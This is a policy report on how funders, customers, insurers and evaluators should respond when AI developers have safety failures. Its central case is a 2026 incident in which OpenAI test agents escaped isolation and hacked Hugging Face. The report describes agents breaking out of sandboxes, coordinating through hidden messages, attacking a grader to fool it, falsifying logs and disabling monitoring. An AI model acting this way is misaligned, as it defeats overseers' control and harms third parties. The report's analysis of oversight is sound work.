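# Whether Funders and Partners Should Stay Engaged with AI Developers After Safety Failures

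## The decision and who has to make it

An AI developer, a company that builds and trains AI systems, relies on many organisations it does not own. Investors and lenders fund it, cloud and chip companies supply its computing power, businesses and governments buy its products, and outside researchers test its systems. When the developer discloses a serious safety failure, each has to choose whether to continue as before, continue on stated conditions, suspend the relationship or end it.

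In this report, a safety failure occurs when a developer's system causes or nearly causes serious harm, or when the developer breaks its own safety commitments or hides that it has done so. An outside partner is anyone outside the developer who provides it with money, services, business, expertise or permission.

The week after a disclosure is a bad time to decide whether to stay engaged, because a bank with a credit line up for renewal, or a hospital running the developer's model in its records system, has only the developer's first statement and some press coverage to go on. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models under test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and its technical report on the incident followed five weeks later, according to the dates in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). Waiting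 for the report means staying engaged in the meantime, because payments, shipments and access all continue by default.

### The partners and what they can withdraw

*Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2022) summarises, identifies nine kinds of actor who can influence an AI company. Investors, for example, can raise concerns, vote, replace directors, sell their shares or sue. Having such tools does not guarantee leverage, the power to change what the developer does. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) borrows a definition from research on collective bargaining, in which a side has power if it can make a breakdown in talks harm its opponent while avoiding or withstanding the harm to itself. The table follows that definition, with the harm a partner can impose in the middle column and the harm the partner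 has to absorb in the last.

| Partner | What it can withdraw | What it loses by withdrawing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shareholders | New money at the next funding round and votes for the current board; an existing stake can only pass to another buyer | Future gains, any board seat, and part of the price if it sells in a hurry |
| Lenders | Undrawn credit and refinancing; sometimes the loan itself, if the developer has broken its terms | Interest, and perhaps the principal if the developer then runs short of cash |
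| Grantmakers | Future grants and the use of their name | Access to staff and a say in the research; little money, since grants earn no return |
| Cloud and chip suppliers | Computing capacity and a place in the queue for new chips | Revenue under long contracts, and in some cases the value of their own shares in the developer |
| Customers | Fees, and the developer's right to name them as clients | A tool built into their own work, plus the cost of moving to a rival |
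| Insurers | Liability and cyber cover, or its renewal | Premiums, and the claims data they need to price AI risks |
| Independent evaluators | Testing, and the credibility that outside testing lends | Access to unreleased models |
| Government buyers | Contracts and approval for official use | Capabilities on which agencies may already depend |
| Regulators | Permission to sell or operate, where the law requires it | Voluntary cooperation, and possibly jobs and tax revenue |

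General liability and cyber policies are practically a prerequisite for selling to large businesses, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), so a developer whose insurer refuses to renew can lose customers as well as cover. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in insurance of this kind.) But insurers have almost no cover to withdraw for the largest risks. Trout considers it all but guaranteed that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Those exclusions, together with caps on each claim, leave the economy largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe.

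Independent evaluators are outside organisations that test a developer's systems or investigate its incidents, such as METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI (2026) brought in to assess its models' behaviour after the July incident. As Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?*, they can look and warn, but they cannot stop anything. They can, however, withdraw their assessments, which the other partners use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that credible outside audits give investors and business users better grounds for confidence, and spare those without in-house experts much of the cost of checking for themselves. An evaluator's departure therefore harms the developer mainly through the reactions of others, who are also left less informed.

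Customers may lose more from a safety failure than the developer does. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an extreme case where the firms that build on a model bear all the reputational losses and regulatory penalties from its accidents, and the provider bears none. The provider first chooses how much to spend on safety. The firms then bargain with it over access fees, and finally choose how much to spend on their own safeguards. In that sequence, customers can punish carelessness only through the fees they negotiate. Real developers do bear some of the losses, contrary to the paper's assumption, but a hospital or a bank can be in a similar position to these customers.

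Regulators have no contract to cancel and cannot stop dealing with a company in their jurisdiction, so their equivalent of leaving is to refuse or revoke permission. They may be reluctant to do so because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues observe, governments depend on these companies for their own operations and in some cases for investment and taxes.

### Four kinds of safety failure

Partners also need to know what kind of failure they are responding to. In an accident, the system causes, or nearly causes, harm that nobody intended. The useful questions are about competence: what went wrong, whether the repair works, and how close the event came to something worse. A partner who leaves at once punishes the developer for disclosing the accident as well as for the accident itself, and other developers will notice.

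Foreseeable misuse is when someone outside the company uses the system for fraud, a cyberattack or another harm that the developer could have expected. It raises questions about the developer's judgement as well as its engineering, such as whether it tested for this use and whether it released the system anyway. This is the easiest failure to write conditions for because the remedies are fairly specific (access checks, monitoring, withdrawal of a feature).

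A broken commitment is a failure even if nobody gets hurt. Since 2023, several leading developers have voluntarily published safety frameworks, which set out how they plan to evaluate and control their most advanced systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that these frameworks vary widely, including on whether a developer commits to deleting a dangerous model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) or only to pausing development. The same conduct can breach one framework and comply with another, so a partner has to read the actual text before alleging a breach. If the developer did breach its framework, a new promise from the same company is less credible than the last, so the partner needs terms that somebody else can check and that carry a consequence if broken.

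Concealment does a different kind of damage because it leaves the partner unable to rely on the developer's reports. Every response short of leaving depends on the partner being able to tell whether the developer is keeping its word, and those reports can't establish that once the developer has hidden an event. The natural response is to suspend involvement until an outsider has seen the records, or to leave if the developer refuses access.

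Insurance contracts already make this kind of distinction. A company can insure itself against accidents but not against its own deliberate attacks, and Trout lists refusing to pay after gross negligence as one of an insurer's ordinary tools. Classifying a case while it is still unfolding is harder. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers at OpenAI had seen some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but understood what it meant only in July. An outsider in the first week could not have told whether this was an accident or a neglected warning.

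### Exit, voice and loyalty

The standard account of this sort of choice is the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm's products, a union's leadership or a city's schools get worse, the people who depend on them can leave, which Hirschman called exit. Or they can stay and try to change things by complaining, organising or voting, which he called voice. He thought economists paid too much attention to exit and political scientists too little. He mocked Milton Friedman for describing a child's withdrawal from school as the direct way for parents to express their views, when they could simply say what they thought. Hirschman's third term, loyalty, is the attachment that keeps some people inside and arguing when they could have left.

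The possibility of exit strengthens voice, since a manager has more reason to listen to a customer who might leave, but actual exit weakens it, because the people who leave first are often those who would have complained loudest. Hirschman's example was parents who move their children to private schools and stop complaining to the public ones. Managers may even welcome such departures. An essay in the Washington Monthly recalls his "lazy monopoly", whose bosses have an interest in letting their most uncomfortable critics leave. Voice should therefore work best when exit is possible but not too easy.

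By that account, an investor who can sell listed shares in a minute has little reason to spend months arguing with the board. A cloud company that has built data centres for one developer can argue, but it can't credibly threaten to leave. A large customer already testing a rival's product, or a venture fund deciding whether to join the next round, is closer to Hirschman's middle ground.

Brian Barry, a political philosopher, objected to his claim in 1974, arguing that whether to leave and whether to speak are separate decisions, so people can also speak up as they leave or stay and keep quiet. In later formal models, voice has no power without a real option to exit. *Taking Voice Seriously* finds that leaders respond when members can leave easily and when they cannot leave, but respond least in between, which is more awkward for partners in that middle position.

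Belfield describes two early cases from AI. In April 2018, fifty signatories pledged to boycott all collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean university, over a research centre's suspected work with an arms company on autonomous weapons. KAIST soon stated that it would not do such work. The same month, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract with the US Defense Department, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. The boycott was a noisy exit in Barry's sense, with a clear way for collaboration to resume, while the Google staff used voice from inside. Belfield attributes the movement's successes to a shared culture and a shortage of AI talent, and a grantmaker or an ordinary business customer may have neither advantage.

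### The four options

A partner that carries on unchanged renews, pays and supplies as before. It may do so out of loyalty, because it weighed the failure and judged it minor, or because nobody considered whether to continue. The developer cannot easily tell which reason applies.

Conditional engagement means the partner stays but sets terms and says what it will do if the developer does not meet them. The terms may include a trigger, which is an event fixed in advance that obliges the partner to suspend its involvement or leave. Insurers routinely set conditions like these. Trout lists several of their methods, including making cover depend on particular safety practices, charging each company according to its own risk, and leaving it to bear part of any loss.

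A partner that suspends its relationship with a developer pauses it without ending it. A lender can freeze undrawn credit, a customer can switch off an integration, and a government can halt new purchases. Suspension gives the partner time to find out what happened and shows that it can manage without the developer for a while. It works less well for shareholders, whose money is already in the company and who can suspend little except their next investment. It also works less well for evaluators, because suspending testing stops them from collecting the evidence that would justify a return.

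Leaving can mean selling shares, refusing to provide new funding, cancelling a contract or ending cooperation. A partner can leave quietly or publicly give its reasons, and it can leave at once or let a contract run out, as Google did with Project Maven.

### What is unusual about AI

Hirschman saw that exit loses much of its force when the alternatives are few and equally bad. If three carmakers all sell unsafe cars, a buyer who switches brands gains nothing and teaches the carmakers nothing. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and their failures are similar. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that both Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their own models hacked real systems during testing. A customer who left OpenAI for either of them in July would not have escaped the problem. Developers face a similar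 bind. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a company that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer.

These companies also need very large amounts of capital. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A developer with obligations on that scale must keep going back to investors, lenders and suppliers, which should give them influence. But much of the money is committed for years. Capital can price the risk, but Rosenbacke and colleagues write that it "more often prices the speed", and partners who have bet on growth have reason to want the developer to hurry.

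The third peculiarity is who gets hurt. Trout separates accidents that harm a company's customers from those that harm third parties. Customers who fear harm will pay less or buy elsewhere, which gives the seller some reason to take care. Third parties can't apply this pressure because they aren't buying anything. Trout's 2025 example of a catastrophic accident that harms third parties was a model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes. The July incident was much milder, but it also harmed a third party. By OpenAI's account, its own customers lost no data, while Hugging Face had intruders on its servers. Hugging Face's chief executive responded by asking OpenAI for complete records and $100 million of computing for cyber defence, as Shah (2026) reports in *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*. Outsiders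 can make such demands, but most have nothing to withhold if the developer refuses. The developer's partners do have something to withhold, but they may have suffered no loss.

### The case for staying and the case for leaving

The case for staying rests on what a partner can learn and who would take its place. A developer that has just had a serious failure is about to rewrite its procedures, and it will listen to the people it already deals with, including its directors, its biggest customers and the evaluators with accounts on its systems. A partner who leaves loses that influence and can no longer tell whether the repair is real. The developer then finds funding or customers elsewhere, quite possibly from someone who never asks about safety, and managers who disliked the partner's questions no longer have to answer them. If careful partners leave whichever company has most recently admitted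 a failure, every company learns to admit less. There is also no faultless competitor to switch to. The partner may end up paying one with the same fault, still undiscovered, after throwing away years of trust at the one company where it could have got that fault fixed.

The case for leaving begins with the partner's money, chips and purchases, which support the next, more capable system. A partner that keeps supplying them after a serious failure is helping to pay for the next failure too. Any conditions it sets for staying weaken over time, because the developer knows how much the partner would lose by leaving, and each renewal increases that loss and makes the next threat to leave harder to believe. Other investors and customers also take a respected partner's continued presence as evidence that the problem is under control. Leaving publicly and explaining why ends that reassurance, gives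 other developers more reason to be careful, and strengthens the position of employees and officials who have been calling for restraint. Above all, a partner that stays risks the safety of people who never agreed to the risk and get none of the returns, in exchange for influence it may not have.

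## Finding out what happened and whether the developer's account can be trusted

Whether a partner should stay or leave depends on facts about the failure, and in the first weeks the developer holds nearly all of them. A partner should try to answer six questions before deciding anything:

- How severe was the failure, counting the harm that could easily have followed as well as the harm that did?
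- Did anyone at the developer see warnings, and what did they do about them?
- How long did the failure go unnoticed?
- Who disclosed it, and would it have come out anyway?
- What has the developer repaired, and has anyone else tested the repair?
- Was the cause a single error or part of a pattern?

Partners will weigh the answers differently. A hospital that runs the developer's model every day needs to know about the repair first. An investor will probably still own its shares when the next failure comes, so it has more reason to ask about the pattern.

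The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is a useful case because the developer, the victim, a team of outside investigators and a state attorney general have given different accounts of it.

### What happened in July 2026

During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents (AI models that can take actions on a computer) escaped from their closed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI says it never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI now sells to the public. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of August 26.

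| Date (2026) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and agents using the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to a hacking test and let the test continue |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal software service, and shuts the service down |
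| July 7 | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asks whether its own data is affected |
| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to suspicious activity in its own systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects that activity to Hugging Face and informs the company |
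| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

OpenAI reported that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. Hugging Face confirmed that the intruders had reached five customer datasets, according to a Vietnamese news report, SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*. Axios reported that agents also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI's own systems. The damage was fairly limited, but the agents had extensive access, and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that the same access at a bank or a hospital could have done far more harm.

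Customers have some reassuring evidence. OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the systems around it, and found that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. If that result holds up, the products on sale are much safer than the models in the July test. But OpenAI made the measurement itself, after the incident.

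The incident was an accident, but OpenAI had at least three chances to catch the problem early. The one in June is the hardest to excuse, because the staff who investigated that alert worked out that agents in the test were passing messages and moving through the network, and still advised that the test could continue. Eight days later, the leaders handling the July 5 outage did not know about the messages, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but only "with the benefit of hindsight". That seems generous to the company, since its own responders knew the main fact in June.

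Agents were on the internet for eleven days before OpenAI noticed, or nearly eight weeks if the count starts in late May. OpenAI's monitoring never caught the attack on Hugging Face itself. By the company's own account, the alert that led it to the break-in was set off by a separate intrusion into OpenAI's systems, which played no part in the attack. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that he did not understand why a leading developer would not watch its agents' logs constantly, which he called "101 of agent monitoring".

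Hugging Face disclosed the incident first. It had contained the intrusion and alerted the FBI before OpenAI noticed anything, according to a Reuters account cited in The Indian Express' *‘Unprecedented event’*. OpenAI deserves some credit for going public a day after it made the connection, but Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, so OpenAI probably could not have stayed silent for long.

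OpenAI's repairs have had mixed results. In its first attempt, in early July, it closed the gaps it knew about and restarted testing on July 7, but agents were back on the internet on July 8. The second attempt went much further. OpenAI blocked the test altogether, cut network access across its research systems, rebuilt the compromised machines and locked away the research model. On July 28 it announced that it had deactivated that model, but the next day it shut down another version from the same family that it had missed. It has since promised stricter isolation and much closer monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work.

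Few outsiders have tested any of this. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate OpenAI's key findings, but OpenAI had retained it to assist its lawyers. According to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. It is unclear whether that happened before or after the summer's repairs, but a plan that relies so heavily on monitoring is weaker if the agents can turn it off.

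### One error or a pattern

The evidence in OpenAI's technical report fits badly with its description of the incident as an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages from other agents. In the first episodes in May, one agent was trying to complete a spreadsheet and another needed a file from a protein database. Neither was in a hacking test, but both looked for ways around their restrictions when they could not get what the task required. OpenAI also found that agents probed in this way more and more during one training run and, as Axios reported, that training sometimes rewarded them for it. A fault that comes from training is likely to appear wherever the resulting model runs.

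The number of known incidents has also grown. On July 28 OpenAI reported a small number of other cases, including four accounts on four services that agents had used during the Hugging Face attack. By early October it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents and was still searching about 50 petabytes of data, according to *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*, a Reuters report in The Standard. OpenAI maintained that Hugging Face was the most severe case.

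On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to the complaint, OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. SGGP, citing NBC News, reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. The state also alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack.

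These figures measure different things. An organisation might receive a notice over one misused password, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the 80 cases were reported by OpenAI itself and are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the allegations, but the July attack was plainly not an isolated incident.

Other developers have had similar problems. Fortune reported that Anthropic reviewed its own records after the Hugging Face attack and found three unrelated cases. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesman, Drew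 Pusateri, complained that the state was singling out one company for a problem that every major lab has found. He may be right, but problems at other labs don't show whether OpenAI's own repairs work.

### How well the first statement held up

A partner who had to decide in July had little information beyond OpenAI's statement of July 21. Much of the statement was accurate, and the company called its findings preliminary. But what was known had changed a good deal by the end of August.

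The July statement described a "highly isolated" test environment and did not mention the earlier warnings. It referred to a combination of models, which many readers took to mean one or two agents, but about 700 had taken part. It described the attack as an attempt to steal the test answers. The outside investigators concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was graded so that they could fool the grader. OpenAI later wrote, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, that it had first understood the incident primarily as a security problem and only afterwards as misalignment, meaning that the models had pursued their tasks in ways their developer did not want.

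One revision went in the company's favour. The July 21 statement called the main model "pre-release", which suggested that it would soon be on sale, but a week later OpenAI clarified that it was a research prototype. OpenAI also said in that update that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. That was true as worded, but it gave readers no hint of an incident disclosed in the August report, in which a relative of OpenAI's next model, Astra, had regained administrator access to part of the company's own systems on July 19.

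None of this proves bad faith. Investigators learn more as they go, and a company that waits until it is certain keeps everyone else uninformed for longer. California, however, alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing. Nearly all of the important corrections made the incident look worse, so it is sensible for a partner to treat the counts in a first statement as minimums and to check what each reassurance covers.

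### The METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research in late July. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist carried out the investigation and published it as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The original plan was for them to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, from the evening of July 29 to the evening of July 31. OpenAI then invited them back for August 5 and 6 and again for August 15 and 16, making six days in all. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by their own estimate.

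OpenAI limited the examination to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data examined came from July 7 or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and why, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test had encouraged the behaviour.

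The list of exclusions was longer. The investigators could not look into the earlier incidents in training, the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems, the extent of the security damage, how well the safeguards had worked, the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry or its planned repairs. They also could not examine whether the behaviour belonged to a broader pattern, how it arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigation could therefore settle almost none of the six questions at the start of this section.

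Even within that scope, the investigators had only partial access. They could not use the research model behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not look for a cause in the obvious way, by changing something in the test, rerunning it and seeing whether the agents behaved differently. They could ask OpenAI for data but could not search its systems themselves. They did interview nine researchers in some depth, and they describe the staff as forthcoming.

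OpenAI also had the right to redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms of the engagement. It removed some background on how the main model was trained and limited the investigators to thirty excerpts from the agents' written reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in their private report. It also suggested changes to structure, emphasis and tone, some of which the investigators made. In return, they could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had cut anything important without explanation. They wrote that it had not, except where they had noted it in the text.

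The investigators had about 1,300 logs, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They checked what they could by hand and found errors, some of which they had missed for a while. The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose log they were reading, which made the misconduct sound milder. The investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them on purpose. They also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the logs, though every case they spotted was a small trial.

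Despite all this, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) described the incident as much larger than people had believed. The investigators also described the agents' instructions, which told them to solve each task in one specified way and warned that other methods would fail. This filled part of a gap Forlini had noticed in OpenAI's report, which left out the prompt.

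### The dispute over the terms

Most commenters on a forum where the investigators posted their findings were grateful for the work but angry about the conditions under which it was done. Several thought it absurd that outsiders could study the attack on Hugging Face but not the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems, which seemed at least as alarming. Others objected to using a model to investigate other models, because the method would fail completely if the models really were hiding one another's misconduct.

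The more basic complaint was that OpenAI controlled too much of the process. It could redact the report and would decide whether to give the same investigators access next time, so one commenter argued that no other industry would call this independent. On this view, OpenAI got the good publicity of an outside inquiry without the scrutiny. Another commenter thought the investigators should have withdrawn publicly once they realised that the agents had begun cooperating before the period under investigation. The investigators had some bargaining power because OpenAI had already announced the inquiry and a walkout would have embarrassed it.

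The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, acknowledge in a footnote that METR depends on good relations with developers and that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but they still stand by their conclusions.

Defenders of the arrangement pointed out that OpenAI had let the team return twice, and that the alternative was OpenAI's report alone. Platformer noted that nothing compelled the company to open up, because US law requires so little of AI developers. The return visits are better evidence than they may seem, because the investigators, who had no formal power, got better data by documenting the shortcomings of what they had. For the first two visits they worked from about 285 logs, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. After they wrote in their draft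 that the data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 logs, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

Later events support both camps. When Greg Casar, a member of Congress, asked OpenAI for its logs, the company replied on August 31 by referring him to the METR and Redwood report, among other documents. Casar wrote back that the response was insufficient and that OpenAI had still not released the logs. OpenAI also took credit for the reports, as critics had predicted. In November, when Pusateri responded to California's lawsuit, he listed "detailed technical and independent reports" as examples of the company's good conduct.

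But the investigators had also published their terms, which Senator Josh Hawley used to criticize OpenAI. In a letter reported by CyberScoop, he accused the company of giving the investigators too little and complained that they "had limited visibility" into what led to the attack and what followed it.

The inquiry raised the count of attackers several hundredfold and overturned the developer's first explanation of the motive, which is unlikely if its independence was only nominal. The investigators were free to reach their own conclusions but had very little control over what they could ask. METR and Redwood were probably right to accept those terms, because they were allowed to publish them. A partner would still be wrong to treat the result as clearing OpenAI, and the investigators warned against doing so.

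### What Hugging Face asked for and what it got

Hugging Face's first public response was friendly. OpenAI's July 21 statement quoted Delangue thanking the company for its collaboration and arguing that no single firm working in secret would solve AI safety. Four days later he demanded the complete records and the $100 million of computing. He wanted the whole research community to be able to study the records, and the computing to help Hugging Face's users build defences with both open and proprietary models. TechSpot noted that he was not asking for cash and had chosen public demands over legal action.

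He flew to San Francisco for a meeting, which OpenAI confirmed. As Shah reported, the company answered the demands only by repeating that the incident was unprecedented and that a technical report would follow.

The two companies kept working together. OpenAI added Hugging Face to a programme that gives security teams trusted access to its models for defensive work. It also helped with Hugging Face's investigation and contributed to Hugging Face's account of the attack, which was published on July 29, four weeks before OpenAI's own. Hugging Face's account is slightly shorter, but Forlini found it notably more technical, with lines of code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems, whereas OpenAI's report is nearly all text.

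Delangue got a partial substitute for the logs. Three outsiders had access to about 1,300 of them, though AI agents did most of the reading, and the public got thirty short excerpts and some paraphrases. There is no sign that OpenAI agreed to the $100 million.

Like most injured outsiders, Hugging Face had little to withhold if OpenAI refused its requests. It also had practical reasons to keep cooperating, because OpenAI held the evidence about how the attackers had got in. It obtained what was easy for OpenAI to provide and useful to both companies. The full logs might have exposed trade secrets, the reason OpenAI gave for many of its redactions, and the computing would have been expensive. A partner with more to withhold could reasonably ask for the logs again, at least for its own expert to read in private.

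### Better access, and evidence the public cannot see

METR has since called for developers to track incidents systematically and examine the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The Decoder reports that METR also wants those researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data, neither of which OpenAI allowed in August.

Part of the difficulty was that OpenAI and the investigators agreed terms nine days after the company had identified its own agents as the attackers, while its staff were still trying to understand the attack. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who already work at a developer and have standing rights to its logs and models, would not have to negotiate during an emergency. They might also have seen the June alert. But they would depend on the developer's goodwill every day, and the pressure that METR's investigators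 admitted to after six days could be stronger after a year. A partner should ask what embedded evaluators may publish without permission and who can remove them.

METR's next major review, of Anthropic, shows how much a reader of public documents can miss. Anthropic had published a risk report claiming that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In its October 20 review, METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

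METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An investor who read only the published report would have thought too highly of the monitoring, even if every sentence in the report was true. The reassurance also depends on the models' limits, which change with every new model, and an investor who read only METR's headline agreement would have missed this.

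A simple way for a partner to use a reviewer who has seen confidential material is to ask whether the private evidence made the reviewer more or less worried than the public text alone. The reviewer can usually answer without revealing secrets, and if the developer forbids an answer, the partner still learns something from the refusal.

### What each kind of account can support

A developer's first statement can establish that something happened and roughly when, and it commits the company to an account that others can check later. That is enough to justify suspending a relationship, but it is a poor basis for concluding that the failure was small, because the company may not yet know the full extent.

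The full report that follows is most reliable where it admits facts that hurt the company. OpenAI had no reason to invent the June 27 alert, so a partner can take it as fact. Statements that the company found no evidence of further harm deserve less weight, because they depend on how thorough the search was, and OpenAI was still searching months later. Any repairs the report describes are unproven until someone outside the company has tried to break them.

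Funders and partners should read the terms of an outside investigation before its findings, because a report provides no evidence about subjects the developer excluded. Damaging findings that remain after the developer's redactions are strong evidence. Neither METR nor Redwood has vouched for OpenAI's safeguards or its repairs.

The injured party knows its own losses best and has little reason to play them down. Hugging Face could date the intrusion and list what the agents had accessed, but it couldn't see what OpenAI's staff had noticed in May. A victim may also be more polite than the facts warrant if it needs the developer's help, or more demanding if it hopes for compensation.

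Governments can force developers to disclose information. OpenAI gave California a count of incidents about three times as high as the number it had published, and no customer or investor is known to have obtained that figure earlier. But a legal complaint is written to win a case, and its numbers may rest on definitions that the developer disputes. A partner whose contract is up for renewal can ask the developer for the list it gave the state, along with the definitions.

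## What influence staying gives

Knowing what went wrong helps a partner only if the developer has some reason to listen. Shareholders ought to be best placed to make it listen, because they own part of the company and can vote. The main theoretical argument for staying engaged is about those votes.

### Why a small shareholder might vote for safety

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares leaving a firm, by selling its shares or boycotting its products, with staying and voting. In its example, a polluting firm can stay dirty and do total harm worth h, or pay a fixed cost d to become clean. Society gains from the cleanup whenever h is larger than d. But the harm spreads so widely that no single investor notices it, so an investor who cared only about money would never pay to prevent it.

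The economists therefore assume that some investors care about other people, if only slightly. Each investor puts a weight λ (lambda), somewhere between 0 and 1, on everyone else's gains and losses. Someone with a λ of 0.01 would give up a dollar if it brought other people more than a hundred. An investor who owns a fraction s of the firm then votes for the clean option if

λ × [h − (1 − s) × d] > s × d

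The right-hand side is the investor's own share of the cost. The left-hand side is the harm avoided minus the cost to the other shareholders, scaled down by λ, how much the investor cares about any of them. As the stake s approaches zero, so does the right-hand side. The investor then votes for the clean option whenever h exceeds d, however small λ is, as long as it isn't zero. A benevolent planner would use the same test.

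Suppose, to use invented figures, that much stricter isolation of an AI developer's tests would cost its shareholders $10 billion in lost time and spare outsiders $30 billion in expected harm.

| Voter's stake | Voter's own loss | Weight on others (λ) needed to vote yes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $5,000 of shares in a $2 trillion company | $25 | About one billionth |
| 5% of the company | $500 million | 0.024 |
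| 20% of the company | $2 billion | 0.09 |
| The whole company | $10 billion | 0.33 |

The small shareholder doesn't have to be a better person than the big one to vote yes. The vote costs them $25 and brings everyone else a net gain of about $20 billion, a trade most people would accept if they thought about it.

Broccardo and colleagues work through a real case in the same way. In 1984 the chemical company DuPont could have burned a toxic substance called PFOA for $19 million, and instead released it into the Ohio River, at a cost to society of about $350 million. The Bronfman family owned about a fifth of DuPont. Incineration would have cost the family $3.8 million, so the family would have preferred pollution if its λ was below roughly 0.01. An investor with a diversified portfolio of $500,000 would have lost 19 cents. (The economists stress that they have no evidence the family took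 any part in the decision.)

When harm falls on outsiders, a large stake gives shareholders a reason to let it happen, even though corporate governance commonly treats the same stake as useful because it motivates them to keep an eye on managers. If the model is right, a venture fund with a big holding in one developer is a poor guardian of public safety, while a pension fund that owns a small share of every company is a rather good one.

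### When most investors are selfish

The result depends on the majority having a λ above zero. If λ is zero, the left-hand side of the inequality is zero and the investor votes no to save $25. So the safety measure passes if 51% of the votes belong to people who care a tiny amount, but fails if 51% belong to people who don't care at all, however strongly the other 49% feel.

In that second case, Broccardo and colleagues find that exit does as well as voice or better. When a minority sells its shares in dirty firms, the share price falls, and managers whose pay depends on it may then clean up. But the lower price also attracts buyers who don't mind the harm, so the effect is always smaller than the proportion of investors who leave.

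People also have to care much more to sell than to vote. In the model, nobody sells unless some investors care enough to bear about three quarters of the clean-up cost by themselves. In the stricter-testing example, selling would require a λ of at least 0.25 if every developer faced the same choice, compared with one billionth for a small shareholder's vote. Selling can even do damage by pushing firms into clean-ups that cost more than the harm they prevent.

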